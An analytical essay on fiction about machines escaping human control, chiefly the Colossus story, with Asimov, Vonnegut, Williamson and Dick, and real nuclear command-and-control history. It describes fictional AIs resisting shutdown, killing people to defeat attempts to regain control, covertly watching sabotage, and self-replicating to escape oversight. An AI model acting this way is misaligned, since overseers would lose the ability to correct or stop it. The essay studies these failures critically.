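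In Ilium the leaders plan to seize about a dozen sites with as little damage as possible and then replace automatic controls with people, one system at a time, but the crowd wrecks almost everything. When Paul tries to save an automatic bakery because the city will need bread, a rebel asks him, "Machine, ain't it?" Another rebel has just blown up the sewage plant. Someone breaks Paul's arm with a rock as he tries to influence a crowd at the power station. A ceremonial mace hits von Neumann while he argues for sparing a radio tower. The crowd tramples Finnerty while he is explaining that the Works should stay intact until they can decide calmly about each machine.

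The leaders had never worked out the judgment they needed thousands of people to share. Their followers had joined for many reasons, including personal grudges and a wish for excitement. One man with a shotgun shoots only the traffic-safety boxes. Alcohol makes things worse. Finnerty says nobody would attack a pillbox sober, and Paul answers that nobody will stop when drunk.

Lasher had always expected to lose. He tells Paul and Finnerty afterward that the odds were perhaps a thousand to one against them, and that he had talked as though victory were nearly certain because otherwise they wouldn't have had even that chance. He cares about having tried, "for the record". Many of his followers risked their lives on a forecast they couldn't check, just as the public couldn't check EPICAC's plans.

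### Why the rebels repair the machines

By morning the government has surrounded Ilium and threatened a six-month blockade. The four leaders decide to use those months to show how happily people can live with almost no machines. Then they drive to the railroad station, where an excited crowd has gathered around a broken Orange-O machine. Bud is repairing it with the former millwright who once fixed Paul's car with a piece of his hatband. The machine fills a cup, and the crowd applauds. The first man to drink goes straight to the back of the line for more. Bud moves on to the ticket machine, and a teenager asks Lasher for a small electric motor to build a gadget that plays drums.

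Paul concludes that people are "already eager to recreate the same old nightmare". Hicks reads the ending similarly, writing that the sight of their followers making gadgets is too much for the leaders. Chapter XXVI offers good evidence for this view. An old railroad conductor complains that the machine that replaced him after 41 years can't deliver a baby or help an old lady down the steps. Paul notices that such people rarely say it was unjust to give their jobs to machines. They complain instead that the designers should have made the machines do more.

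But the crowd seems to be cheering the repair of the Orange-O machine rather than the drink, which nobody would buy before the revolt. When the millwright fixed Paul's car, the rest of his road crew crowded in to hand him tools, scrape the battery terminals and tighten the valve caps, and Paul saw "the uplift of creativity" in their faces. At the station the millwright, who had been desperately unhappy, is proud and smiling. The failure of the automatic saloon also suggests that people cared about more than the product, since customers in Homestead abandoned it as soon as they could choose a bartender.

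The engineers also enjoy working on machines. During the night, Paul and Finnerty sit outside Building 58 and remember recording Rudy Hertz's movements and running his lathe from the tape. Finnerty says he was probably never happier, and that he was so absorbed he "never looked up to notice anything else".

If people mainly want skilled work, those at the station have part of what the letter asked for, because they are controlling machines and feel useful. But the work is temporary, because the station won't need a ticket clerk once the ticket machine runs again, or Bud and the millwright once they have repaired everything. This can happen without anyone at the station wanting it, since each repair is enjoyable and seems useful on its own.

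The crowd could still have repaired the bakery and left the ticket window to a person, which is the kind of choice the letter had proposed. Paul and Finnerty watch Bud work, but neither suggests it. They go back to the car, and the four leaders drive to the roadblock and surrender.

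## Why Colossus cannot be switched off

In both Jones's novel and Sargent's film, no one can reach Colossus once it is running, including the people who built it. They planned it that way, and the President of the United States presents this to the world as an advantage. Nobody could blow Colossus up, whereas Vonnegut's rebels had at least some chance of doing that to EPICAC XIV.

### The handover

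At the start of the film, Charles Forbin, the chief designer, walks alone through halls of machinery under the Rocky Mountains. He starts Colossus, leaves, and closes a bomb-proof door behind him. A drawbridge slides back, and radiation fills the moat around the machine. Colossus has its own nuclear reactor, so no one can stop it by cutting the electricity.

The President then goes on television. *Overview — Colossus*, an essay on the website Sci-fi Interfaces, reproduces his speech. He says that a machine has been responsible for defending the free world since three o'clock that morning. Colossus studies intelligence, decides whether an attack is about to begin, and if so fires its own weapons immediately, but it "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat." It can, he says, take in more knowledge than any genius, and it has no fear, hatred or envy.

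Most of the President's speech describes what Colossus can do. Only the last claim is about when it will act, and that depends on what Colossus counts as a threat, which the President doesn't define.

Jones's novel takes place in the 1990s, and its President makes nearly the same speech. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's statement that "no human being can touch Colossus". Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the responsibility and ignores him. The film's Forbin has fewer doubts. In *Colossus*, a review of the film, Jovial Jay describes him and the President as delighted with what they have made.

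Some viewers find the missing off switch hard to believe. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, another essay on Sci-fi Interfaces, accepts nearly everything else in the plot but asks who could have thought leaving out the switch was a good idea. Pynadath (2007) offers an answer in *Evil AI @ The Movies* by comparing Colossus with HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose higher functions an astronaut can shut down. HAL came from a space exploration program, while Colossus was built by the military. The military feared other people more than the technology, so it designed Colossus to keep out anyone who might interfere, presumably the Soviets.

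The novel gives the military a good reason for this fear. Jack Fisher, one of the senior mathematicians in the office that programs Colossus, is a Soviet spy. If the office had an off switch, he could have used it on the morning of an attack.

### Why a threat can be stronger without a way out

The risk of sabotage is one reason to remove the override. Another is that an enemy might expect the President to lose his nerve or hesitate until it was too late. An example with two countries shows why this matters, using invented numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for each side.

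| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender does not retaliate | +10 | −50 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −100 | −60 |

The defender threatens to retaliate. But after an attack, retaliating would only make things worse for the defender, because the attacker would fire its remaining missiles. A defender who thinks only about the future will do nothing and get −50 rather than retaliate and get −60. The attacker can work this out beforehand, so it expects to gain 10 and attacks.

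Now suppose the defender hands its missiles to a machine that always retaliates. The attacker would lose 100 by attacking, so it does not attack, and the defender gets 0 instead of −50. The defender is better off because it has given up the choice of whether to retaliate. Theorists call this a credible commitment, a threat or promise that others believe because whoever made it can no longer back out.

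An override would spoil the deterrent. If the President could stop Colossus after the first bombs fell, he would have the same reason to do nothing as he had without it, and the attacker would know that. The attacker must also know that Colossus exists, so the President has to announce it. Guardian, the Soviet computer, could not have deterred the United States while the Soviets kept it secret.

The example also shows that a deterrent doesn't need to be certain. If the attacker thinks the chance of retaliation is p, it expects 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p from attacking, which is negative whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. A President with an override might still retaliate out of anger, or a general might do so after losing contact with him. If the attacker thinks there is a one in ten chance of retaliation, it will not attack. This weakens the argument for a sealed machine. The argument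 is strongest against an off switch that the enemy could use, since that could reduce p to zero, but the President could address this by guarding the switch better.

Real governments have found this logic attractive. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that watched for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the country's leaders, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official. An American first strike that killed the leadership would therefore not have prevented retaliation. But Perimeter left the decision to a person, so it was a weaker commitment than Colossus.

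Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a country could use automation to support aggression. They gave members of the British parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they help. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a research paper on automated nuclear threats, reports a follow-up study designed as a harder test. Automation still made threats more credible, but its effect on whether they worked was no longer statistically significant. The paper also found that making such threats has drawbacks. Surveys can't show what a government would do in a real crisis, but these suggest that the President's reasoning in *Colossus* is not foolish.

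The reasoning has two serious weaknesses. The first is that a machine that always retaliates will also retaliate when it wrongly detects an attack. Suppose that without the machine there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that does the defender 50 units of damage, and that with the machine there are no attacks, but a false alarm leads to a full exchange that does 60. The machine is then worth having only if it starts a war by mistake less than once in 120 years. Nobody could tell from a few years of exercises like SAGE's whether its error rate is that low.

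The example's other weakness, which does more damage in the story, is that it assumes the machine will only retaliate after an attack. Engineers usually find and correct a machine's faults after building it. If they give up the ability to correct it, they have to get its aims right beforehand. Colossus's purpose is to prevent war. Retaliation is one way to do that, but taking control of everyone who has missiles would be more reliable, and nothing in the President's speech rules it out.

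### Colossus finds Guardian

In its first message, Colossus warns, "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM." It gives the location of a Soviet computer that the CIA had missed, although the agency had seen signs of a large defense project. Soon afterward the Soviets announce the computer, called Guardian. Forbin says that Colossus may be built better than he thought.

Colossus has found a hidden threat, as a defense computer should, and this probably makes people trust it more. But the discovery, made within hours of Forbin sealing up the machine, also shows that he had misjudged it. He treats this as good news because the surprise favored his country.

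Colossus then asks to communicate with Guardian. According to Hachette, a publisher of the novel, it is by now processing data more than 100 times faster than Forbin had expected, and he is worried that it can make requests at all. That ability should probably have troubled him more than the speed. A fast machine might still do only what its makers intended, but a request they had not designed it to make suggests they were wrong about its aims. Forbin agrees to the request because talking to Guardian seems consistent with defending the country.

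Both governments allow the link. The film's President hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. Each side first takes steps to protect its secrets, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*.

The two computers begin by exchanging the multiplication table, and the staff are amused to see the world's most powerful machines start with 2 × 1 = 2. Less than an hour later, the machines have reached calculus. After studying the printout for a few hours, Forbin tells the President that it contains a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. He says science seems to be advancing "hundreds of years within a matter of seconds".

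People can often check mathematics they could never have discovered, because they only have to follow the proof, but checking takes time. If the machines print a page a second and a mathematician needs an hour to check each one, keeping up would take 3,600 mathematicians working without a break. Physics is harder, because someone also has to compare a new law of gravitation with measurements. Forbin can't have done this in an afternoon. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the film never really demonstrates the machines' intelligence, so viewers have to take Forbin's word for it.

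Even if Forbin understood physics perfectly, he could not use it to work out what Colossus intends to do. The rest of the conversation might have helped, but the machines now switch to their own language, which no human can interpret. People can still see that messages are passing, but they no longer know whether their precautions are protecting any secrets.

This finally alarms the two governments, and they agree to cut the link. Each mainly fears that its computer is passing its military secrets to the other side. They have not yet considered that the machines might have common interests against both of them.

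### The cut link and the missiles

A map in the American situation room shows Colossus testing one connection after another. "It's trying to find an alternate route," Forbin explains. *Routing Board* (2019), an essay on this display, asks why anyone would cut lines in the middle of a network of about 40 points. It would be easier to cut the few lines that lead directly to Colossus.

The essay suggests that Colossus cannot be switched off partly because people still want it to do its job. Forbin says it monitors the world through more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices. If his staff cut them all off, the United States would have no defense, and Colossus might take the sudden loss of signals for the start of an attack. So they try to cut only one connection, and Colossus can use the others to look for a way around it.

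Both machines demand the link back and warn that they will act. Jovial Jay notes that the scientists think Colossus is bluffing. This would be a sensible guess about a human government, which wouldn't risk losing its cities over a telephone line, but Colossus has no cities to lose. In the example with two countries, a threat was hard to believe because carrying it out left the defender 10 worse off than doing nothing. Colossus would suffer no such loss, and its makers have put it where nobody can punish it. They wanted the Soviets to believe its threats, and the same features make its threats against its makers believable too.

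Colossus fires a missile at an oil field in Siberia, and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The Americans restore their side of the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets say they are trying to reconnect but can't do it in time. The American missile destroys the oil field and a nearby town. *Overview — Colossus* gives the death toll as hundreds of thousands.

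*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* calls this an unreasonable deadline, since the Soviets had already given in. Inflexible deadlines are a general problem with automatic threats. A person who sees that the other side is trying to comply can wait another ten minutes, but a machine can do so only if its designers allowed for it or if it chooses to.

The novel is slightly gentler here. Both leaders give in, and the machines destroy both missiles in flight, although the explosions still kill thousands.

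In the film, both governments lie to the public. The Americans say a missile went off course during a test and destroyed itself, and the Soviets say a meteorite hit the town. They may be trying to prevent panic, but they also ensure that nobody outside a small group can help them or object to what they do next.

### The attempts to regain control

Forbin arranges to meet Guardian's designer (Kuprin in the film, Kupri in the novel). In the film they meet in Rome, where they expect to talk without the machines listening. Colossus demands to speak to Forbin, and his staff eventually admit where he is. The machines then threaten Moscow with a missile unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin, which they do. Forbin had planned only for avoiding the machines' attention, and hadn't allowed for his staff telling them the truth or a government killing its chief scientist to save Moscow.

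Colossus next has the staff install cameras and microphones, and keeps Forbin under guard. To communicate with his colleagues, Forbin says that Cleo Markham, another scientist, is his mistress and that they need privacy. Colossus asks how often he requires a woman. When he says every night, it replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants. They settle on four nights a week.

This plan assumes that Colossus knows too little about people to recognize the lie. It works better than any of the others, and Forbin gets his private conversations. But they only let people make plans. To carry one out, somebody still has to type in a program or open a missile, and Colossus can watch them.

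The programmers try to overload Colossus with a modified version of an ordinary test program, assuming that it will run anything that looks routine. Colossus notices the change, has the men responsible shot, and names their replacements. Viewers in 1970 might have expected the plan to succeed. Frame Rated's *Colossus* mentions an episode of the television series *The Prisoner* in which the hero defeats a supercomputer with a one-word question.

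The plan to disarm the missiles is much better, because it doesn't depend on outwitting Colossus in its own field. Pynadath observes that a machine with a nuclear arsenal hardly needs superior intelligence, since it could succeed just as well with a single rule of firing at anyone who refuses its demands. If so, people could defeat it by taking away the weapons, however clever it was. The two governments plan to replace the triggers with fakes during maintenance, and expect the work to take three years. Colossus then orders them to aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, which gives crews an excuse to open every missile, so they can replace the triggers much faster.

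The plan works only if Colossus misses almost every replacement. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 missiles and each replacement has one chance in a thousand of being noticed. The chance that Colossus notices none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each has one chance in a hundred, the chance of success falls to about 1 in 23,000. The crews can't stop early, either, because ten working missiles could still threaten ten cities. Colossus has cameras in the silos, so the real odds are probably bad.

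Colossus notices that people have tampered with warheads, but says nothing while they celebrate. In the film, it then explodes two missiles in their silos, killing thousands. In the novel, it explodes one of the tampered warheads and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

Forbin's team had not prepared for a machine that would try to become stronger. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* connects this with instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals can take the same intermediate steps, such as improving themselves and gaining control of resources. Colossus needs cameras, a voice and a bigger computer whether its goal is to prevent war or start one. After each failed attempt to switch it off, Colossus is stronger than it was when people sealed it in the mountain.

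### World Control's offer

Colossus and Guardian merge, and the combined machine addresses the world as the voice of World Control. It says that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and offers people a choice: "Obey me and live or disobey and die." It calls freedom an illusion and says that people will lose only their pride, and that obeying a machine should hurt their pride less than obeying other human beings.

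World Control also says that it had to kill thousands in order to save millions later. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* takes this seriously and estimates that wars have killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in all of history. The killings look justified on those numbers, but they would look justified on almost any numbers. If World Control kills 10,000 people to reduce the risk of a war that would kill 500 million, it saves more lives than it takes, on average, as long as the killings lower the chance of that war by more than 1 in 50,000. Such a small change can't be measured, so nobody could show that World Control was wrong.

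The essay itself objects that people got through the Cold War without a Colossus, which it credits to statesmanship, public education and some luck. The choice was therefore never simply between Colossus and a nuclear war. The risk may still have been large, since people can survive a large risk once.

World Control counts the war it prevented as a success and does not count its own missile strikes as war. Its purpose seemed too obvious to define at the press conference, but that purpose allowed it to destroy a town.

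World Control plans an even larger computer, on Crete in the film and on the Isle of Wight in the novel. All the residents will have to leave, including half a million on Crete. World Control tells Forbin that people will come to love it because they will see that it serves their interests. Forbin replies, "Never!" The film ends there, but Jones ends the novel on a less certain "Never?"

The prediction could come true. People in Asimov's story follow the Machines because doing so has made them prosperous, and the grandchildren of the people Colossus rules might follow it for the same reason if it really did end famine. Frame Rated says Sargent wanted audiences to fear at first that the computer would take over, and by the end to fear that it would not.

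The United States hands its missiles over to Colossus on a particular morning, and the President announces the time. Nobody could name the day when Asimov's Machines took charge of the world economy, or when the advice of Vonnegut's EPICAC became a decision. Within about a day of the handover, people realize what they have done. They know what they are fighting and start to resist at once, but they have already given away the weapons they would need. In Asimov, no missiles protect the Machines, but Stephen Byerley can't establish that they have done anything wrong.

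Colossus is also more open about its reasons than Asimov's Machines. When people ask what it wants, it usually tells them, and it generally does what it says. But its explanations are of little use to people who cannot override it, and it hides what they most need to know, that it has been watching them disarm the missiles.

### A false alarm in 1983

The President in *Colossus* wants to take nuclear decisions away from people because people are emotional and slow. A real incident 13 years after the film gives some reason to leave those decisions with people. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

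Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

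Petrov used information from outside the warning system. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. The Greenland radar's near-certainty in 1960 did not take this kind of calculation into account.

A programmer could have given the Soviet computer a rule that five missiles do not count as a first strike. But someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have begun with five missiles. Petrov could notice that something was odd without having prepared for it.

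The Petrov incident is weaker evidence for human judgment than people sometimes suggest. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even, and another officer might have passed it on as genuine. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have rejected a warning he had confirmed. The case does show that a person between the sensors and the missiles can correct a mistake that the designers did not foresee. Colossus, as the President describes it, has nobody in that position.

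### What nuclear states promise now

No nuclear-armed state publicly proposes to build a Colossus. On November 16, 2024, the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on December 1, 2025, takes note of this statement and urges other countries to make similar ones. It also takes note of a broader affirmation by France and the United Kingdom, in which they promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

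Under the American and Chinese statement, a president could rely on an AI system for everything he knows about an attack, as long as he makes the final decision himself. He could override the system but might have no good reason to. The French and British wording also covers the information that reaches him, so it seems to protect someone in Petrov's position.

The General Assembly goes further than either, demanding human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, including any part that uses AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own.

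None of the nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a school of international studies in Singapore, says that the resolution is not legally binding. It also reports that the American, British and French governments objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and that Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first.

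These votes don't show that any of the nine wants automatic launches, since a government can intend to keep people in charge and still object to other countries telling it how. The United States seems to have had a wider objection too. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it also voted against a more general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation said the measure might lead to centralized global control of the technology.

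The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says that AI is already moving into the systems that inform the decision, without the necessary safeguards. It calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how its systems could fail. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early warning is already partly automated, and that AI could improve how the system processes and verifies information. With better verification, Petrov might not have had to guess. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and worsen the blind spots in their thinking.

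The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. Perimeter would probably have satisfied the American and Chinese statement of that principle, since a person made the final decision, though that person might have been a junior officer in a bunker who could not reach anyone to ask whether the war was real. Other countries would also have trouble checking whether a state was keeping its promise. The General Assembly asks governments to describe their safeguards voluntarily, and only as far as national security allows.

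## Other stories in which checking fails

Nobody can check Colossus because its builders sealed it in a mountain. Other writers of the period put the weak point in less dramatic places, such as the figures that go into a computer or the form on which a customer complains. Asimov returned to the subject several times, often with Multivac, a giant government computer in more than a dozen of his stories from 1955 on. He modeled the name on UNIVAC, which he took to mean a machine with one vacuum tube. In his 1986 collection *Robot Dreams*, he admits that he could imagine a bigger computer only by adding more tubes, until Multivac was as large as a city.

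### False data and a tossed coin

In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), Earth has just destroyed its enemies, the Denebians, and crowds are cheering Multivac for the victory. Meanwhile, three men who depended on it confess to one another. John Henderson, the chief programmer, says the data became worthless in the second half of the war because civilian and military leaders were hiding their failures and Earth had lost its reliable information about the enemy. He changed the figures until they looked right. Max Jablonsky, who interpreted the results, had lost his good technicians and didn't trust his spare parts, so he adjusted the results by intuition. Lamar Swift, who led the war, doubted the reports he received and made his hardest decisions by tossing a coin.

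Swift settled his hardest choices with a coin, so they would have come out the same whether Multivac was perfect or broken. The victory is therefore very weak evidence that the computer worked. If he faced ten such choices with one right answer each, he would get them all right about once in a thousand tries. Either Earth was extremely lucky, or most of these choices mattered less than he feared. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a choice is often hardest when both options look equally good, and then flipping a coin does little harm and keeps an enemy from predicting the decision.

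Each man had a sensible reason to override the machine, but they all did it in secret. Henderson assumed that Swift would replace him if he admitted the data was bad. Jablonsky heard three times that someone was misusing an annex of Multivac, where Henderson was making up figures, but he ignored the reports because he thought the results were worthless anyway. As a result, people credit Multivac with decisions that the three men made, in part by tossing a coin, and it will soon return to peacetime problems with an undeserved reputation. Nobody can test that reputation, because nobody knows what a working Multivac would have advised with accurate data.

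*Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) treats the story as a demonstration of human arrogance. Fear seems at least as important. Henderson says that belief in Multivac was all that kept up morale, and Swift found the responsibility for his decisions unbearable.

The story also undercuts "The Evitable Conflict", in which an official assures the World Co-ordinator that hardly anyone could invent false figures consistent enough to fool the Machines. Henderson does something close to this for years, with a computer's help. Multivac was in poor repair and may have had weaker defenses, but other writers had the same idea. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a mathematician's survey, describes two examples. In "Sam Hall", the chief programmer of a police state starts a revolution by entering records that blame rebel acts on a man who doesn't exist. In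 "2066: Election Day", a computer chooses the president by testing the candidates. The few men who understand exactly how it works can still inspect it, but they use that access to cheat and decide who passes.

### Forgotten arithmetic

*The Feeling of Power* (Asimov, 1958) is set in a distant future in which nobody can multiply without a machine. Computers have long designed other computers, and the President of Earth's federation asks how anyone can know how they work. Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby. People designed these machines, so they are simple enough for him to follow, and he works out from them how to do arithmetic on paper. A senior programmer brings Aub before a general and a congressman, and Aub multiplies 17 by 23 for them.

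In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", a congressman checks Aub's hand-calculated answer, 391, on his pocket computer. The computer has become the standard for judging human arithmetic. Even Aub knows that seven times three is 21 only because the computer has always given that answer. If all the pocket computers developed the same fault, everyone would conclude that Aub had made a mistake.

Someone who knows a little arithmetic can check a product without repeating the multiplication. They add the digits of each number until one digit is left. To check that 17 times 23 is 391, they reduce 17 to 8 and 23 to 5. Multiplying 8 by 5 gives 40, which reduces to 4. Since 391 also reduces to 4, the answer passes. A wrong answer picked at random would pass only about one time in nine. The test takes seconds and needs no machine, but nobody in the story could have done it before Aub's discovery.

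Vonnegut's *Player Piano* describes the same kind of loss at an earlier stage, while a few machinists are still alive. Asimov is more hopeful about recovering a lost skill. Aub can work out multiplication from an old computer because the machine carries out the entire rule, but nobody could recover a machinist's trade from the tape of his movements. If Asimov is right, a society that can no longer inspect its newest machines might still learn something by keeping the old ones.

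In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power," a technician named Aub rediscovers how to do arithmetic by hand, but the skill doesn't give people any more control over their lives. A general works out that a ship without a computer would take a fifth of the time to build and cost a tenth as much. He then proposes putting men inside missiles to do the calculations, because a man is easier to replace than a computer. Aub kills himself, and the project goes on without him. The general's plan for people is worse than what they suffer in Vonnegut's novel, where the economy has no use for them.

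Asimov wrote in *Robot Dreams* that his idea of pocket computers weakening people's arithmetic had become a real concern among teachers. The forecast was only partly right, since people who own calculators still know what multiplication is. Schools would have had to stop teaching arithmetic for generations to cause the complete loss in the story.

### An election with one voter

In "Franchise" (1955), Multivac chooses one American to represent all the others. For the election of 2008 it picks Norman Muller, a store clerk in Bloomington, Indiana. He answers questions rather than voting for a candidate, and Multivac combines his answers with its other data to decide every national, state and local race. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) quotes one of the questions, about what he thinks of the price of eggs.

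Muller's father-in-law, Matthew, who once voted in the ordinary way, explains that people grew impatient with counting votes all night, so they built machines that predicted the result by comparing the first few returns with returns from the same places in earlier years. The machines improved and needed fewer and fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one person.

Real polls also rely on samples, but a sample of one adds almost no information. When opinion is evenly divided, the typical error in a random sample of n voters is 50/√n percentage points, which is 1.6 points for a thousand voters, 5 for a hundred, and 50 for one. Multivac picks its voter carefully instead of at random, but it must already have a model of what the country thinks to identify a typical voter. Nearly all of the result therefore comes from that model, and Muller can do little to correct a mistake in it.

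In "Franchise", nobody can correct Multivac's forecast, because it has replaced the vote count. People learned that UNIVAC's 1952 forecast was good because the country still counted the votes. The last full election in the story was about forty years ago, so Multivac must compare Muller's answers with very old returns or with results it produced itself. A small error could grow from one election to the next, with no vote to reveal it.

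An election also lets people remove a government, whether or not a computer could have predicted the result. Matthew says he might want to "vote cockeyed just for the pleasure of it", and a voter who can surprise politicians has some power over them. Vonnegut's Americans still vote, but for an office that has lost its power, while Asimov's no longer vote for the office at all. Citizens in both stories therefore have no peaceful way to change course.

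"Franchise" also reverses the mistake in the war story, where the public credits Multivac with decisions that people made. Muller's wife tells him everyone knows that choosing the president is Multivac's responsibility. He answers that people still curse a truck farmer named Humphrey MacComber for the bad administration elected in 1988, because he was the voter that year. They blame him for the computer's choice. In both stories, the public makes its mistake because it can't find out who decided what.

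### Help that nobody can refuse

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in 1947 in Astounding Science Fiction, which published "The Evitable Conflict" three years later. Small black robots called humanoids come to a town from a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in return for permanent service.

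Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, refuses to sign, and the humanoids don't force him. But one of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't need to work. A customer returns the robot she bought last week. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan and demands payment on the old ones. The trucking company has already signed. When Underhill runs a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over. Each person who accepts the offer takes away something Underhill would need to refuse it.

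The Prime Directive is hard to live with because it gives weight only to safety and happiness, and the humanoids decide what counts as harm. Early in the story, Underhill enjoys mending a screen door with a hammer and nails. He would surely accept a one in a million chance of serious injury to do this, but a machine that must guard him from harm has no reason to let him. The humanoids tell him that driving is also too dangerous for people. The directive also requires them to obey, but they refuse any order that involves risk.

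Unhappiness also counts as harm, and the humanoids treat it with brain surgery. The outcome check then fails, because a survey taken after the operations would show that everyone was content however bad the system was. The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the machine that controls them, fails, and comes out of surgery cheerful. Underhill then assures the humanoids that he is happy, because he fears what they will do if he isn't.

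Sledge can't correct the directive because he protected it from interference, fearing that other people would turn his machines to war. The builders of Colossus made the same choice for a similar reason. Colossus predicts that people will come to love it, and the humanoids could use surgery to make such a prediction true. Williamson's story is also the best reply to Susan Calvin, who thinks it might be wonderful if machines prevented every conflict, because the humanoids do prevent conflict and Underhill is left with nothing to do. The humanoids' sales talk already includes the exception Calvin allows the Machines, that they may harm one person to protect others.

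### Factories that keep producing

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) takes place five years after a world war. A network of automatic factories, hardened against attack, still decides what the survivors need and delivers it by truck. The factories are also using up the raw materials people would need to make things for themselves. Three men destroy a delivery to get the network's attention, but the truck radios for an identical one. When the men act disgusted by the milk, they get a checklist of possible complaints.

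The checklist is an outcome check, and it probably works well for the faults its designers thought of. A customer can use it to report that milk is sour, but not to say that he wants the factory to stop making milk. The men get around this by writing in a blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". The phrase means nothing, so no standard reply fits it, and the factory sends a machine that can talk. But the machine can't handle concepts, and the men fail to persuade it to shut the network down.

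Customers in *Player Piano* drive an automatic saloon out of business by drinking somewhere else. The survivors in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" can't shut down the factories this way, because nobody pays for the deliveries and a factory loses nothing when people throw its milk away.

The men then try a cleverer plan. They set neighboring factories competing for scarce materials, and the factories go to war. When the fighting stops, the men search a ruined factory for machines to salvage. They discover that a hidden level is sending out metal seeds, each able to build a miniature factory. At a hypothetical rate of two new factories per existing factory each year, one factory would become 59,049 in ten years.

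Unlike *Colossus*, "Autofac" suggests that a system that repairs and copies itself may not need to be intelligent to escape control. Colossus defeats people by outthinking them, and joins its Soviet counterpart against both governments. Dick's factories are too limited to hold a conversation and they fight each other, but people still can't stop them. Like Vonnegut's EPICAC XIV, they have no aims beyond their instructions.

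### Bombers that nobody can recall

In *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a false alarm sends American bombers to waiting points outside the Soviet Union. This has happened before, and the procedure is supposed to be safe because crews must turn back unless they receive an order to attack. This time an equipment fault sends one group the order, and jamming stops the crews from checking it by radio. By the time they can hear the President, they are required to ignore him, because an enemy could imitate his voice. He helps the Soviets shoot at the bombers, but Moscow is still destroyed. To prevent a full-scale war, he has an American bomber destroy New York.

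The procedure resembles the one President Eisenhower approved in 1958. It prevents an attack when no order arrives, but not when a false one does. The plot requires both a false order and a crew that is unable to check it. If one alert in 1,000 produced a false order and crews were unable to check one order in 100, the chance of disaster over 2,000 alerts would be about 2 percent. This assumes that the two failures are independent, but an enemy who sees bombers approaching has good reason to jam their radios. If jamming prevented checks during every alert, the chance would rise to about 86 percent.

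*Fail-Safe* supports the central argument of *Colossus*, since in both books people give up an override so that an enemy can't use it, and then need it themselves. But the machinery in *Fail-Safe* has no goals of its own, and people carry out every step of the attack. A person in the chain of command is a safeguard only if he is allowed to act on his doubts. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged an alarm false in 1983, was free to question whether the warning made sense, but the pilots in *Fail-Safe* are under orders not to.

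The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) combines the two dangers. According to Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000), civilization ends when an American attack that nobody can call back sets off an automatic Soviet doomsday weapon.

### A history written by a computer

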